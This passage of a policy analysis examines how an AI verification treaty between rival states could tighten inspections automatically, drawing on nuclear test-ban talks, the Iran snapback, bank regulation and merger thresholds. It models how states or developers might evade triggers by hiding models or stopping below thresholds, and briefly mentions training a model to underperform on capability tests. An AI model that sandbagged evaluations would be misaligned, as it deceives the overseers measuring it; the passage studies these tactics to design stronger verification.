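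### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union were stuck in this way over nuclear testing for about three years. According to a chronology in Time, Moscow proposed three on-site inspections in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20, and withdrew the offer in November 1961. Khrushchev accepted inspections again in December 1962. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman* (1962) records that the Soviet ambassador was optimistic because the difference now was "only how many".

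The two sides never agreed on the number of inspections. Soviet diplomats thought the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four a year, while Dean remembered suggesting eight to ten. The State Department's official history, *Summary of Print Volume VII*, also gives Dean's explanation that the conversations were informal and had no interpreter.

In April 1963, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the West had reduced its demand from about twenty inspections to seven. They explained in their letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1963), that neither side would move further because doing so would look like giving up a point of substance without getting a finished treaty in exchange. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first and the procedures afterwards, and the West wanted the reverse. In July Khrushchev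 withdrew his offer to allow inspections, and the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests.

The two states' schedule has to specify the number of visits per round (30, then 69) and what inspectors may do on each visit, because agreeing on the principle of inspection was not enough.

The letter also mentions an idea from neutral countries for a multi-year quota of inspections that inspectors could use flexibly. If the two states pooled tier 1's 120 visits a year over three years, the 360 visits would be enough for one full year at tier 3. Inspectors could respond to a jump in capability without asking anyone, but a full year at that pace would leave no visits for the other two years.

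### Nuclear inspections that each state could refuse

The need for fresh consent also held back inspections under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had secretly pursued nuclear weapons while the IAEA was checking the material Iraq declared. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to places with no declared material.

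The board could not impose the protocol, so each state had to accept it separately. Most did, but Brazil and Egypt still had not after 25 years. Iran signed it in 2003, stopped applying it in 2006, resumed in 2016 under its nuclear deal and stopped again in 2021.

The IAEA could make some improvements without asking states for consent. In the mid-1990s, its existing agreements gave it enough authority to start taking environmental samples at sites it could already visit. A broad right of access therefore goes out of date more slowly than a list of permitted techniques, but a state that fears espionage will want the list.

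### Changing what happens without agreement

A default rule determines which tier applies if the parties fail to agree on anything new. The current tier stays in force under a consent rule, while an automatic rule moves the parties to the next one.

Suppose tier 2 would cost one of the states 2, after counting what it gains from inspecting its rival, and the collapse of the agreement would cost it 10:

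| | Cost of accepting tier 2 | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Consent rule | 2 | 0, since tier 1 continues |
| Automatic rule | 2 | 10, since refusal ends the agreement |

The state blocks the step under the consent rule and accepts it under the automatic rule. The inspections are the same in both cases.

The two states could still make a deal under the consent rule. If tier 2 is worth 6 to the rival, any payment between 2 and 6 would leave both states better off. If bargaining took no time or effort, they would reach tier 2 under either rule, and the default would only determine who pays. In practice, the default also determines which inspections apply while they argue. The test-ban negotiators argued for almost three years, long enough for an indicator that doubles every four months to double almost nine times.

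The automatic rule stops working when a state would lose less by leaving than by accepting the step. If the state would lose only 1 by leaving, because it is far ahead or has little to fear from an uninspected rival, it would leave rather than accept a loss of 2. The loss from the step may also grow. If it doubles every year from 2 while the loss from collapse stays at 10, the state will prefer to leave after about 2.3 years.

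A state can also threaten to leave without meaning it. Suppose the rival would also lose 10 if the treaty collapsed, and thinks the threat is genuine with probability *q*. Insisting on the step gains the rival 6 if the threat is a bluff and loses it 10 if not, so insisting is worthwhile only if 6(1 − *q*) is greater than 10*q*, or *q* is below 37.5%. If *q* is higher, the rival will waive the step even though it is supposed to be automatic.

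### What theories of treaty design predict

Political scientists have studied when states make agreements flexible, and their results only partly favour an automatic rule.

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models cooperation in two phases. States first bargain over the terms, then enforce them in a repeated game where each is tempted to cheat. If states expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement becomes easier because a state that cheats has more future cooperation to lose. But they will also live with the terms for longer, so they bargain harder and may hold out for a better deal.

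On this account, an automatic schedule moves all the hard bargaining to the start, when each state is negotiating over tier 3 as well as tier 1. That is probably still an improvement, because at signing neither state knows which of them will be ahead when the trigger is reached. But the treaty may take longer to sign, and there would be no verification in the meantime.

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested a related problem by having participants repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changed. The model predicts that a longer future makes the outcome less efficient, because a party that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to keep to today's terms. The results supported the prediction. The lead in AI can shift quickly, so two states that planned to renegotiate each tier would face the same problem every time. Settling the tiers in advance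 helps only if the stronger state cannot reopen them.

Koremenos (2001), however, argues in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* that the less sure states are about how an agreement will divide its gains, the more they will want to limit its duration and renegotiate once they have experience. They have less reason to do so when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because they then learn less from experience. Both conditions hold strongly for AI, because nobody knows who would gain from mutual inspection, and a state that fell behind could hardly tell whether the treaty was the cause.

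In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos tested related predictions on a random sample of agreements. States chose a fixed duration more often when uncertainty was high and they were averse to risk, and less often when doing so was burdensome. Two states agreeing on AI inspections will therefore probably want an expiry date or a scheduled review. This is compatible with automatic tightening if the tightening schedule stays in force until the states agree on a replacement. If the schedule lapses, the state that prefers lax inspections can get them by waiting.

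States are most likely to renegotiate an agreement after it has harmed them. Haftel and Thompson (2018) argue in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* that states reopen treaties when they learn about the legal and political consequences of their commitments. The first tier 2 inspection that exposes a valuable secret could therefore lead the two states to renegotiate.

An escape clause provides a different kind of flexibility by letting a party temporarily suspend an obligation in return for a penalty. It is most useful when governments cannot predict the pressures they will face at home. Suppose a state normally loses 2 units by complying with tier 2, but would lose 12 in a domestic crisis, and loses 10 by leaving the agreement. Without an escape clause, it leaves in a crisis. If it can postpone inspections and lose only 4, for example by accepting extra visits later, it postpones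 in a crisis and complies the rest of the time.

The postponement must be too short to hide a violation. A two-month postponement would cover the entire 56-day run at two large sites, and a 30-day postponement would be long enough for a state that used four sites.

### Procedures from existing treaties

Treaties have several ways to change obligations without asking every member to ratify again.

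The simplest approach is a step that needs no decision. Under the 1990 protocol on underground nuclear tests, either side could measure a large explosion by the other without a vote by any body.

Shipping conventions use tacit acceptance, under which silence counts as consent. Amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea needed acceptance by two thirds of its members, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 reached that number. The 1974 convention reversed the default for most technical rules. An amendment normally takes effect after a set period unless objections come from more than a third of the members, or from members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Governments have updated the rules regularly since then. The subject and most of the governments were the same before and after the change, so this is unusually good evidence that the default matters. However,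 a government that objects isn't bound by the amendment, and inspections couldn't work with that exemption.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, goes further by allowing a two-thirds majority to adjust the limits on chemicals it already controls if consensus fails. That majority must include majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change binds all parties, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each country must ratify. States might similarly let a majority raise the number of visits but insist on ratifying a new kind of access.

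The Chemical Weapons Convention has an easier procedure for technical changes to its annexes than for amendments. Its Executive Council recommends a change, which takes effect if no member objects within 90 days. If a member does object, the full conference can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority. Members agreed in November 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the Salisbury poisoning that prompted it. The drafters excluded the rules on challenge inspections from this procedure, and states accept technical updates more readily when the updates don't give inspectors access to new places.

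Under a reversed veto, parties vote on whether to prevent a step, so a veto lets the step take effect. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal used this method for reimposing sanctions.

Several of these procedures lose their advantage when a treaty has only two members:

| Procedure | What happens if nobody acts | Can one of two states block the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh consent | Nothing changes | Yes |
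| Step that needs no decision | The step takes effect | Only by disputing the trigger |
| Tacit acceptance | The change takes effect | Yes, since one objector is half the members |
| Qualified majority | Nothing changes | Yes, since two thirds of two means both |
| Changes to technical annexes | A recommended change takes effect | Yes, since an objection leads to a vote |
| Reversed veto | The step takes effect | No |

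Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement stays flexible if few parties have to approve a change. With only two parties, this depends on both agreeing, because no majority can overrule a reluctant one. The two states should therefore write tiers 2 and 3 as steps that take effect without a new decision, perhaps with a reversed veto that lets them jointly stop a step that has become pointless.

### The Iranian snapback

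The Iran deal lifted United Nations sanctions in exchange for limits on the country's nuclear programme and strict inspections. Its drafters knew that any permanent member of the Security Council could later veto new sanctions. Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*, an interview with the nonproliferation expert Kelsey Davenport, describes how they avoided this. A participating state could notify the Council of significant non-performance, and the Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution *continuing* the sanctions relief. If it passed nothing, the old sanctions "snapped back".

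France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent such a notification on August 28, 2025. They cited a stockpile of enriched uranium more than 40 times the agreed limit and Iran's rollback of IAEA monitoring, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). On September 19, the Security Council rejected the resolution to continue sanctions relief, with four votes in favor and nine against. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later. Each resolution needed nine votes in favor, so the sanctions would have returned even if no country had held a veto.

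Russia, China and Iran called the notification null and void. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, sets out their three arguments:

- The E3 had not tried in good faith to settle the dispute.
- They had not gone through the deal's own dispute procedure first.
- They had broken their own commitments, so they could not rely on the deal against Iran.

International courts have treated the last argument with caution. The argument about procedure is more awkward for the E3, because they once told Iran that it could not reduce its commitments before exhausting the same procedure. Britain answered that the mechanism required only a notification by a participant that believed there was significant non-performance, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

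Bad drafting made the dispute worse. Polyanskiy (2025), in *Letter dated 11 August 2025*, gives Russia's position that the dispute procedure set time limits without saying when they began, whether weekends counted or how a case moved from one stage to the next. Filling these gaps required consensus, and the participants had left them open since 2020. Polyanskiy argues that the procedure could therefore never begin, so no valid notification could follow. If that argument were accepted, any participant could block the snapback by refusing to agree on the missing rules.

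The mechanism was also due to expire on October 18, 2025. Davenport explains that the E3 would have lost it if they had waited, so the date helped determine when they acted.

Most Council members consider the sanctions legally in force, but the bodies that should oversee them barely function. The sanctions committee decides by consensus, even on its own agenda. In its first nine months, it held no meetings, had no agreed chair and approved none of the eight experts proposed to monitor the sanctions (Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026)). Russia and China also objected to its draft reports. In September 2026, a day after the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council, they opposed another attempt to revive the committee (Massoud's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026)). A week later, 11 members supported extending the expert panel's mandate, but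 Russia and China vetoed the extension (Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026)).

According to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, the committee has no fixed term, but the panel's mandate had to be renewed. Without a new decision, the sanctions would therefore continue, but the mandate of the panel that was supposed to monitor them would expire.

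The snapback restored sanctions, which any willing state can apply on its own, but it could not restore inspections, which need the cooperation of the inspected state. Gulf News reports that UN inspectors have been unable to verify the status of Iran's enriched uranium since the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025. For the same reason, it is harder to tighten verification automatically than to impose sanctions automatically. The treaty can make tier 2 a legal duty, but the inspected state still has to let the inspectors in.

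### Whether the quarrel only moves to the trigger

The main objection to an automatic rule is that a state that can no longer block the step will argue that the trigger wasn't met. The Iranian case supports this, since states came to argue over who could notify the Council and how. In 2020 the Council's president had already refused an American attempt to use the snapback, because the United States had left the deal.

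A dispute about a trigger is narrower than a negotiation. In 1963, either side could defend almost any number of inspections. If the two states have already fixed the test, the scoring method and *L*, they can argue only about whether a model passed. They can also decide beforehand what happens during a dispute, which matters most if the panel is divided.

Suppose the joint panel has three members from each state, and all six vote as their governments wish. A 3–3 tie leaves both states in tier 1 if certifying a crossing takes a majority, but moves them to tier 2 if rejecting it does. A seventh, neutral member could break the tie, but the states might never agree on one. They could instead approve a list of neutral experts at signing and draw one by lot for each case.

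Which state bears the burden of proof can shift the date of the step as much as the trigger level does. Suppose *L* is a time horizon of 20 hours and the measurement could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the state that wants tier 2 must show that the true horizon is above 20 hours, it needs a reading of 46 hours. If the reluctant state must show that the true horizon is below 20 hours, the step starts at a reading of 8.7 hours. The two readings are 2.4 doublings apart, or nearly ten months when the horizon doubles every four months.

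Placing the burden on the reluctant state makes sense for preparation, which exposes little. For inspections inside the sites, the states might use the panel's central estimate. In either case, if a state denies the panel access to its best model, the panel should treat the trigger as met, since the state could otherwise stay in tier 1 by refusing to be measured.

Every stage also needs a deadline that ends it without a decision. This timetable fits into the three months that the earlier calculations allowed for measurement:

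| Day | What happens | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The panel receives access to the model | The trigger counts as met |
| 14 | Tests end | The panel uses the results it has |
| 44 | The panel certifies or rejects the crossing | The crossing counts as certified |
| 58 | Last day to object, with evidence | The certification is final |
| 88 | Neutral arbiters rule on any objection | The certification stands |

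The treaty should count calendar days from an event that neither state controls, such as a fixed testing date each quarter. Hiring and installation can continue during an objection, so that objecting does not delay them.

This still wouldn't bind a government that denies the whole procedure is valid. At a Council meeting in June 2026, Russia dismissed the UN Secretariat's view of the snapback as "erroneous and unlawful", according to the United Nations. A clear procedure makes such a denial look more like a breach, which discourages refusal but can't prevent it.

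### What the states must settle at signing

The deadlock over the UN experts suggests that a state that cannot stop a step will try to stop the people who carry it out. The two states should therefore approve the tier 2 inspectors, equipment and budget when they sign. They could agree that the inspectorate's nominee for any vacancy takes office unless both states object.

The cost is manageable. By the earlier estimates, tier 2 needs 88 inspectors instead of 38. Paying the extra 50 for a year would cost $4 million to $6.5 million at the rates of existing inspectorates, or $25 million to $150 million at the rates of leading AI companies. The states could deposit this money at signing, to be released when the panel certifies the preparation trigger, so that neither could delay the step by withholding its contribution.

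Advance funding can build part of a verification system before a treaty takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its signatories have paid a preparatory commission to build roughly 300 monitoring stations and laboratories around the world. On-site inspections still cannot start until the treaty is in force.

Domestic approval can also block a step. American treaties need the support of two thirds of the senators voting. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty passed by 80 to 19, but the State Department's history describes Senate approval as a concern throughout the negotiations, and Kennedy included several senators in the delegation to the signing. If tiers 2 and 3 each needed a new vote with an independent 70% chance of success, both would pass 49% of the time. Asking for consent to all three tiers at once avoids the later votes, though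 some legislators will object to approving inspections years before they know what the inspections would reveal.

Besides ratifying the treaty, states need domestic laws that give inspectors access to private companies' sites. The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. A similar exception for an AI treaty would again make inspections depend on a state's consent at the sites that matter most. The states should exchange their implementing laws before the treaty enters into force, and treat a later law that blocks a tier as a refusal.

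Provisional application, in which states apply a treaty before they finish ratifying it, could start tier 1 and preparation early, but it is easy to end. Iran began applying the Additional Protocol provisionally in 2016, and a law its parliament passed in 2020 led it to stop a few months later. Provisional application is therefore a reasonable way to start counting chips, but a poor basis for inspections that a rival will depend on.

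### More assurance exposes more secrets

Daley gives a reason to expect each tier to become more burdensome over time. He draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures a rival can also reveal weaknesses for the rival to exploit in a later crisis or war. Khrushchev similarly treated more than three inspections a year as spying.

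Daley argues that AI makes this worse because the problems worsen one another. Better AI helps inspectors recognise violations but also helps them infer other secrets from the same records. If a state responds by disclosing less, the other state is less sure that it is complying, and domestic opponents there use that uncertainty to demand more access.

In the running example, the cost of tier 2 therefore isn't fixed at 2. A log of chip use that reveals little when the states sign might let a rival's AI reconstruct a training method a few years later. The detection goal would be the same, but the cost might have risen to 5. Capability growth triggers the step and also makes it more revealing, so the automatic rule is hardest to sustain when it is needed.

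Limiting what inspectors see would keep the cost down but also make them less likely to recognise a violation. If they recognise only half the violations they see, tier 2's 69 visits give them the 57% chance of detection calculated earlier. An opponent of the treaty could then truthfully say that tier 2 was missing its 90% goal, which would start the next round of Daley's cycle.

Each tier therefore needs a limit on disclosure as well as a detection goal. For example, a jointly run technical body might see the job logs, while the rival government learns only whether the logs match the state's declarations. States may be unable to meet both requirements with current tools. Shih and colleagues conclude that practical arrangements acceptable to both the United States and China still need research and testing.

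As the tools improve, the technical body could have standing permission to replace any inspection method with one that reveals less and meets the same detection goal. Neither state would lose by such a change, so neither should need to approve it, and inspections at a given tier could become less intrusive without the states reopening the treaty.

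## Strategic timing by states and developers

With an automatic rule, everyone knows in advance what will trigger the next step. If a score above *L* brings tier 2 inspections, a state or company can try to control when that score appears. It might hide a strong model, stop just short of *L*, or finish its most sensitive work before the stricter inspections begin. Hiding a model breaks the treaty, but the other two choices don't, so penalties for breaches won't deter them.

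### Hiding a model that has crossed the line

Suppose a state has a model above *L* and doesn't tell the panel. Staying in tier 1 is worth 10 a month to the state, and it expects to keep the secret for six months, so it gains 60. Exposure would cost it 200. (These numbers are invented and have their own scale, separate from the costs in the bargaining example.)

| Chance of exposure | Expected cost | Gain from delay | Does concealment pay? |
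|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 60 | Yes |
| 30% | 60 | 60 | Break-even |
| 40% | 80 | 60 | No |

The break-even chance of exposure is the gain from delay divided by the loss from exposure, here 60/200 = 30%. This assumes the state keeps the gain even if its rival eventually finds out.

The state hides the model while tier 1 is in force, so tier 1 inspections must provide that 30% chance of detection. The inspectors' 50% chance of finding a violation in each round applies to a forbidden run at two sites, but a finished model can be stored at one. Inspectors who visit 30 of the 100 sites in a round have a 30% chance of visiting the right one, and two rounds in six months raise this to 51%. If they recognise the model only half the time, the chance of detection over six months falls to 28%, which is too low to deter concealment.

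Three more visits per round would bring the chance of detection back to just above the 30% break-even. If the delay is worth 15 a month instead of 10, the break-even rises to 45%, and inspectors need 52 visits per round. If the rival would, to save the treaty, overlook half of the violations it discovers, the expected loss from exposure is only 100 and the original break-even doubles to 60%. Inspectors also cannot find a model at an undeclared site by visiting declared sites more often.

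Tier 1 therefore has to be strict enough to reveal capability, even if the states aren't yet very worried about forbidden runs. Job logs, interviews with engineers and searches for undeclared sites probably matter more for this than extra visits, because inspectors might learn about a model from any of them without visiting the chips used for it.

A company may also hide a model from its own government. The company would then benefit from the delay while the state bore most of the consequences of exposure, so hiding the model could be worthwhile for the company even at a far higher risk of exposure. National law would have to impose consequences on the company, for example through the penalties for false disclosures that Dean and Larsen recommend.

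### Test results that arrive late or not at all

Developers have commercial reasons to withhold results even without a treaty. In November 2026, OpenAI released its models' perplexity scores, which measure how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) explains that the company hesitated because the scores give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

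So far, other developers have not followed OpenAI in publishing perplexity scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls on Anthropic, Google and others to do so. He quotes the policy lawyer Nathan Calvin, who has no inside information but strongly suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic contains similar scores. Calvin's suspicion illustrates a difficulty for a treaty panel, which usually can't tell whether a party is withholding a number to protect a trade secret or to delay tighter verification requirements.

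If the panel presumes that a threshold has been crossed whenever a party withholds data, it doesn't have to guess at the party's motives. But the presumption doesn't help with models the panel doesn't know about. It also penalises a state that has a real security reason for refusing or that lost its records by accident, so such a state needs a short period to supply the data another way.

Unannounced testing dates help against delay. If the panel tests on the same day every quarter, a developer that finishes a model the day after has three months before anyone tests it. If the panel instead draws lots each week, with a 1 in 13 chance of testing, the average number of tests is the same, but a model has only a 35% chance of going three months untested. The deadlines for certification can still run from the day of the draw, which neither state controls. The drawbacks are a panel on permanent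 standby, interruptions to the developers' work, and disputes about whether a half-trained model counts.

The panel can also review past records. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of exposing a hidden model at the time, and a later review of stored logs and models has an independent 15% chance. The combined chance of exposure is 1 − 0.8 × 0.85 = 32%, just enough to make concealment unprofitable in the example. Later reviews would require developers to keep old models and detailed logs for years, and those archives would attract thieves. A government may also care less about a penalty that arrives after it has left office.

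A developer could also submit the right model but train it to do badly on the test. Besides further training before the test, the AI Futures Project suggests having AI auditors read all of the company's AI research for signs that someone taught the model to underperform. This would give the auditors access to almost everything a rival would want to know. The AI Futures Project points out that people can limit leaks by shutting down an AI auditor and wiping its memory afterwards, but two rival states would first have to agree on an auditor that neither had tampered with.

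### Bank rules that acted too late

American bank regulation uses automatic triggers. Under a 1991 law, regulators sort banks into five categories by capital and must take increasingly severe action as a bank drops to a lower category. Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the public fund that insures them. Congress introduced this system, called prompt corrective action, after critics blamed regulators for acting too slowly during an earlier banking crisis.

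*Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the system worked in the next crisis. It covers January 2006 to September 2010, when 569 banks went through the process. Every one that failed caused a loss to the insurance fund. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that never went through the process.

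That comparison doesn't prove the rule was useless, because the two groups of banks may have differed in other ways. Regulators told GAO that the rule helped them close banks in an orderly way and encouraged other banks to raise capital. But the abstract of *Fixing prompt corrective action* reports that forensic studies of the crisis found a higher average loss rate on failed banks than before the rule existed. The severity of the crisis could explain some of the increase.

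The clearest failure was in timing. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, on average for over a year. Regulators could have acted on what they knew, but in many cases they took no enforcement action or waited until the last days before the bank failed or reached the capital trigger. Capital tends to fall only after bad loans, weak earnings or poor management have damaged the bank. GAO found that measures of loan quality and ready cash predicted failures and identified banks that the capital trigger had missed.

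Early studies warned that capital levels could be a late signal of trouble at banks. In 1991, GAO sampled 72 cases and found that capital was typically a lagging indicator, and that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of them. *The Use of Capital Ratios to Trigger Intervention in Problem Banks*, a 1996 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, concluded that the capital thresholds would probably take effect only after examiners had identified the problem banks.

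The same weakness reappeared when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, at an estimated cost of $22.5 billion. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that regulators had identified problems at the banks as early as 2018 but did not escalate them in time. Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198% between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33% at similar banks. GAO recommended that Congress add triggers based on something other than capital, but Congress had not acted by February 2026.

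Of the 29 experts GAO surveyed in 2011, 23 wanted to change the bank rules, and adding another trigger was among the three options they favoured most, yet the rules still rely on capital. An AI treaty would be even harder to correct because both states would have to agree to add an indicator, so they should include several when they sign.

The watch lists suggest a further safeguard. If tier 1 inspectors have good reason to believe that a stronger model exists, the treaty could require the panel to test for it within, say, 30 days. Without this rule, inspectors may know about the model for a year before the official indicator reflects it. The rule would lead to some unnecessary tests, and states would need to agree beforehand on what counts as good reason.

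### Stopping just below the line

A developer can avoid a step without breaking any rule by keeping its models slightly below *L*. Economists have studied similar behaviour among companies, usually by comparing the number of firms or deals just below a legal threshold with the number they would expect there without the threshold.

Companies in the United States must notify the antitrust agencies before completing a merger above a certain size. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* covers all mergers and acquisitions by US firms from 2001 to 2019 and finds 28% to 45% more deals than expected just below the threshold. The acquiring firms and their competitors became more valuable and raised their prices, which suggests some of the avoided reviews would have mattered.

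In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) studied an abrupt rise in the merger notification threshold in 2001. Among newly exempt deals, investigations fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Because companies changed their behaviour when the threshold changed, this is stronger evidence that the rule itself caused the change. In *How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann found that exempt mergers of dialysis clinics reduced the quality of care, as measured by hospital admissions and deaths.

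*Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* cites official figures showing that in fiscal 2020 the agencies investigated only about 8.4% of deals within $50 million above the threshold. Notification also takes time and money, so fear of investigation cannot explain all of the clustering, but a fairly small chance of investigation seems to have been enough to influence many companies.

Companies also cluster below thresholds in other kinds of regulation. In France, many labour laws apply once a firm has 50 employees, and many firms have 49 but few have exactly 50. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and estimates that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) finds US companies clustering below several disclosure thresholds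 that regulators introduced between 1992 and 2012. It estimates the total cost of complying at 4.1% of market value for the median public company. The effect can also be modest or fade. After a 2002 law tightened accounting rules, slight clustering appeared below a US threshold of $75 million in publicly traded shares, but it had virtually disappeared by 2010.

An AI developer decides the size of a training run in advance, so it can stop short of a compute threshold about as precisely as a firm can stop hiring at 49 employees to avoid rules that start at 50. It has much less control over a test score. A panel should not rely on statistics to catch developers staying just below either kind of threshold, because it will never have thousands of cases. OpenAI's newly published list, for example, has 13 models in about four years. The panel would have to look at individual models and ask why a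 run ended early or why a company never tested an obvious improvement.

Under American merger law, the agencies deal with this problem by disregarding any device that companies use for the purpose of avoiding notification and judging the deal by its substance. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) discusses a recent test of this rule, in which Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, another chip maker, and agreed to hire its key employees instead of buying the company. The two did not notify the agencies, apparently because of this structure, and in March 2026 two senators suggested that Nvidia may have broken the rule.

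A similar clause in a treaty would let the panel count a model that a developer had deliberately kept just under the threshold, but purpose is difficult to prove. A developer might also stop training because money ran out or a better method came along, and a panel of three members from each state could easily split over the reason.

Using several indicators makes stopping short more difficult, but how much more depends on the rule for combining them. The earlier comparison between "any one of three" and "at least two of three" assumed random errors, whereas a developer that wants to avoid a step can choose which indicators to hold down. It must keep all three below their trigger levels under "any one", but only two under "at least two". Strategic behaviour is therefore a reason to prefer "any one", despite its higher false-alarm rate.

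Gradual steps reduce the reward for stopping short of a threshold. Moving from tier 1 to tier 2 adds 39 visits per round all at once. Suppose the treaty instead added three visits for each point on the capability index, over 13 points. If delaying the whole step is worth 10 a month, delaying one point is worth only about 0.77 a month, or 4.6 over six months. If the loss from exposure is still 200, hiding a single point is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 2.3%, compared with 30% for hiding the whole step.

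Tightening in small steps works only if the rival punishes small lies severely. If the penalty for exposure shrank with the lie, to 200/13 or about 15, the break-even would be 30% again. A developer hiding a model that was 13 points better would also gain as much as before. And the panel would have to certify 13 small changes, each smaller than the uncertainty in some measurements. Gradual steps work best for visits and don't suit monitoring equipment, because inspectors either have a working device at a site or they don't.

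### Rushing before stricter checks begin

Parties can also respond to a rule by acting early. After signing a treaty but before it takes effect, a state might rush through training runs that it would not want to explain later. The AI Futures Project expects something similar even under a pause that requires companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Before the pause begins, companies might generate large amounts of training data to use after it ends.

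A burst of research computing before the start date and a drop soon after it would suggest that a state had rushed work to avoid inspection. To remove the incentive, the states could preserve all their computing records on the day they sign and have the panel's first measurement cover every model that already exists. Governments sometimes date tax changes from the day they announce them for the same reason. However, a state might refuse to sign if it had to open up work that it did when it had no reason to expect inspectors.

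A second rush could come while inspectors prepare for tier 2. In the earlier schedule, nine months of mobilisation follow a certified crossing, which is enough time for several forbidden 56-day runs. Extra tier 1 visits during those months would help, but would take inspectors away from tier 2 training.

Inspectors may make better use of their time by reviewing past records. Suppose a run has a 50% chance of escaping its only tier 1 inspection, and tier 2 inspectors who later examine the logs have a 90% chance of finding it. If the two checks are independent, only 5% of such runs escape both. The true figure would be higher, because a state that hid the run from the first inspection probably also altered the logs. Still, a cheater could no longer count on being safe once tier 1 ends.

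### Research progress stored for later

If a treaty limits the models that a state may train, the state's researchers can still keep finding better methods. Lifland calls the resulting stock of unused software progress a "software overhang". When the state is allowed to train again, or decides to break the treaty, it can use all of that progress in one run.

A treaty that only tightened inspections would give states less reason to stockpile improvements, because they could use each one as it came. The two states in the running example have more reason to stockpile, since their treaty forbids certain training runs. A state might also hold improvements back to keep its best model below *L*.

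Suppose methods improve threefold a year, so that two years of stored progress makes a run nine times as effective. In a normal year, better methods and more compute together also increase effectiveness by a factor of nine. The state could therefore gain a normal year's progress in a single run, plus any gain from using more chips. If *L* is twelve months below the danger level, a model trained this way could jump from just under *L* to the danger level when mobilisation was only starting.

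The stock may now be growing faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. At that rate, a state could store in two months what used to take over a year.

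The comparison is rough because some of the fall comes from larger training runs, which nobody can store. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small.

Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measures, until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to go further. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) supported the idea but thought it worse than other ways to slow down. Perplexity is a concrete number, but a company could make its model's score worse without making the model much less useful, so auditors would need to examine the training methods and data. Companies would also keep improving their methods under the limit,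 so if a company broke it or the industry relaxed it, progress might return close to its original trend.

Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that almost every way of slowing AI leaves developers with something they could use later. Restricting companies' research compute leaves them with chips they can switch back to research, and delaying the use of finished models leaves them with the models. The AI Futures Project compares spare compute to "dry tinder" because it could allow very fast progress once an international agreement dissolved. Its plan for such an agreement includes "mutually assured compute destruction" to address this risk.

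Larsen and colleagues argue that stored progress makes a limit counterproductive only if the faster progress at the end outweighs the time gained beforehand, and that this burst may never come if the limit lasts or if developers lift it gradually. This seems right for a limit meant to buy time for safety research. A verification schedule can tolerate less of a burst, because its inspectors need about a year to get ready, however much time the states gained earlier.

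To spot a growing stock, a panel could look for growth in research staff and experiments while the best model's score stays flat. It could also have each state train a small model with its best current methods and estimate what a full-sized run would achieve. The rule would then respond to what a state could build as well as what it has built. But a state's newest methods are among its most valuable secrets, and this test would risk exposing them to the panel in tier 1, when the states have agreed to only light access.

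Alternatively, states could slow the research itself. Larsen and colleagues want limits on progress in methods alongside any limit on training, and Lifland argues that auditors could check such limits using verified reports of how companies use their compute. This would require a much broader treaty, which would also restrain useful research.

### Setting off a step to burden a rival

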